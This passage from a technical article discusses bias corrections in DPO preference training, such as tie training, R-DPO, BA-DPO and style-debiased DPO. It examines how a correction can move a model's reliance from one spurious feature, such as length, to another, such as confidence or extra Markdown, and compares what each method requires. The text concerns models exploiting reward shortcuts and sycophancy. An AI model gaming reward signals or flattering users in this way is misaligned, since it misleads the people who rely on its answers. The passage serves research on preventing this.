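It is harder to establish whether the model exchanged length for confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while factual accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may simply have left less room for recalling facts and expressing doubt. Lamparth and colleagues classify a result as harmful substitution whenever another spurious feature changes and true quality falls, even if the change didn't cause the fall.

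They also prove that a correction can look the same on a fixed set of responses whether it succeeds, shifts reliance to another feature or removes something useful. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The proof changes only the reference policy, which affects what the trained model writes but not the evaluation data. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs has this limitation in DPO. Comparing the model's own answers with and without the correction can distinguish the three outcomes, but only for the features the evaluator measures. The researchers recommend tracking correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more reference policies.

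A survey of 30 published works on corrections found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that all the corrections failed. In five of the works, including the paper that introduced R-DPO, true quality fell in at least one setting.

There is less direct evidence of substitution under DPO, though two results from Ferrara and colleagues are consistent with it. In their test, R-DPO's published length penalty came with extra Markdown, and gender bias remained when their BA-DPO corrected for gender but not race.

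### What each method requires

The methods differ mainly in what developers must know before training:

| Method | Needed in advance | Extra cost | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Pairs of equal quality that differ in style | Finding or writing the ties and training on them | 1 billion parameters |
| Selective tie learning | A pool of reliable ties | A first DPO run and a score for every tie | 1 billion parameters |
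| Style-debiased DPO | Reference answers, a judge of factual agreement and a consistent difference in style | A judge's score for every pair, with much longer answers as a side effect | 8 billion parameters |

R-DPO and SamPO need less preparation because they target only length, while BA-DPO requires naming each attribute that might bias annotators. Drawing responses from more writers requires no such preparation, but it helped only a little in the earlier experiments.

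If a judge wrongly rates the answer about the Earth's shadow as accurate as the correct one, tie training would teach the policy to be indifferent between them, while style-debiased DPO would teach it to prefer the wrong one. Even a strong judge's verdicts often change with the scoring method. On QuALITY's multiple-choice pairs, gpt-5-mini judged about 11% of the rejected responses wrong when it saw only the two answers, and about 33% when it also saw the article and the score included how closely each answer followed the article. The scoring method therefore determined the direction of training for at least a fifth of the pairs.

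For factual questions with a reference answer, reversing the labels on style-only pairs has the largest measured benefit, if developers also control answer length. For open-ended chat, random labels seem safer because they don't require every pair to differ in style in the same way. No experiment has yet compared the two methods on the same data. *Style-Debiased DPO* suggests doing so by keeping its style-only pairs and randomising their labels instead of reversing them.
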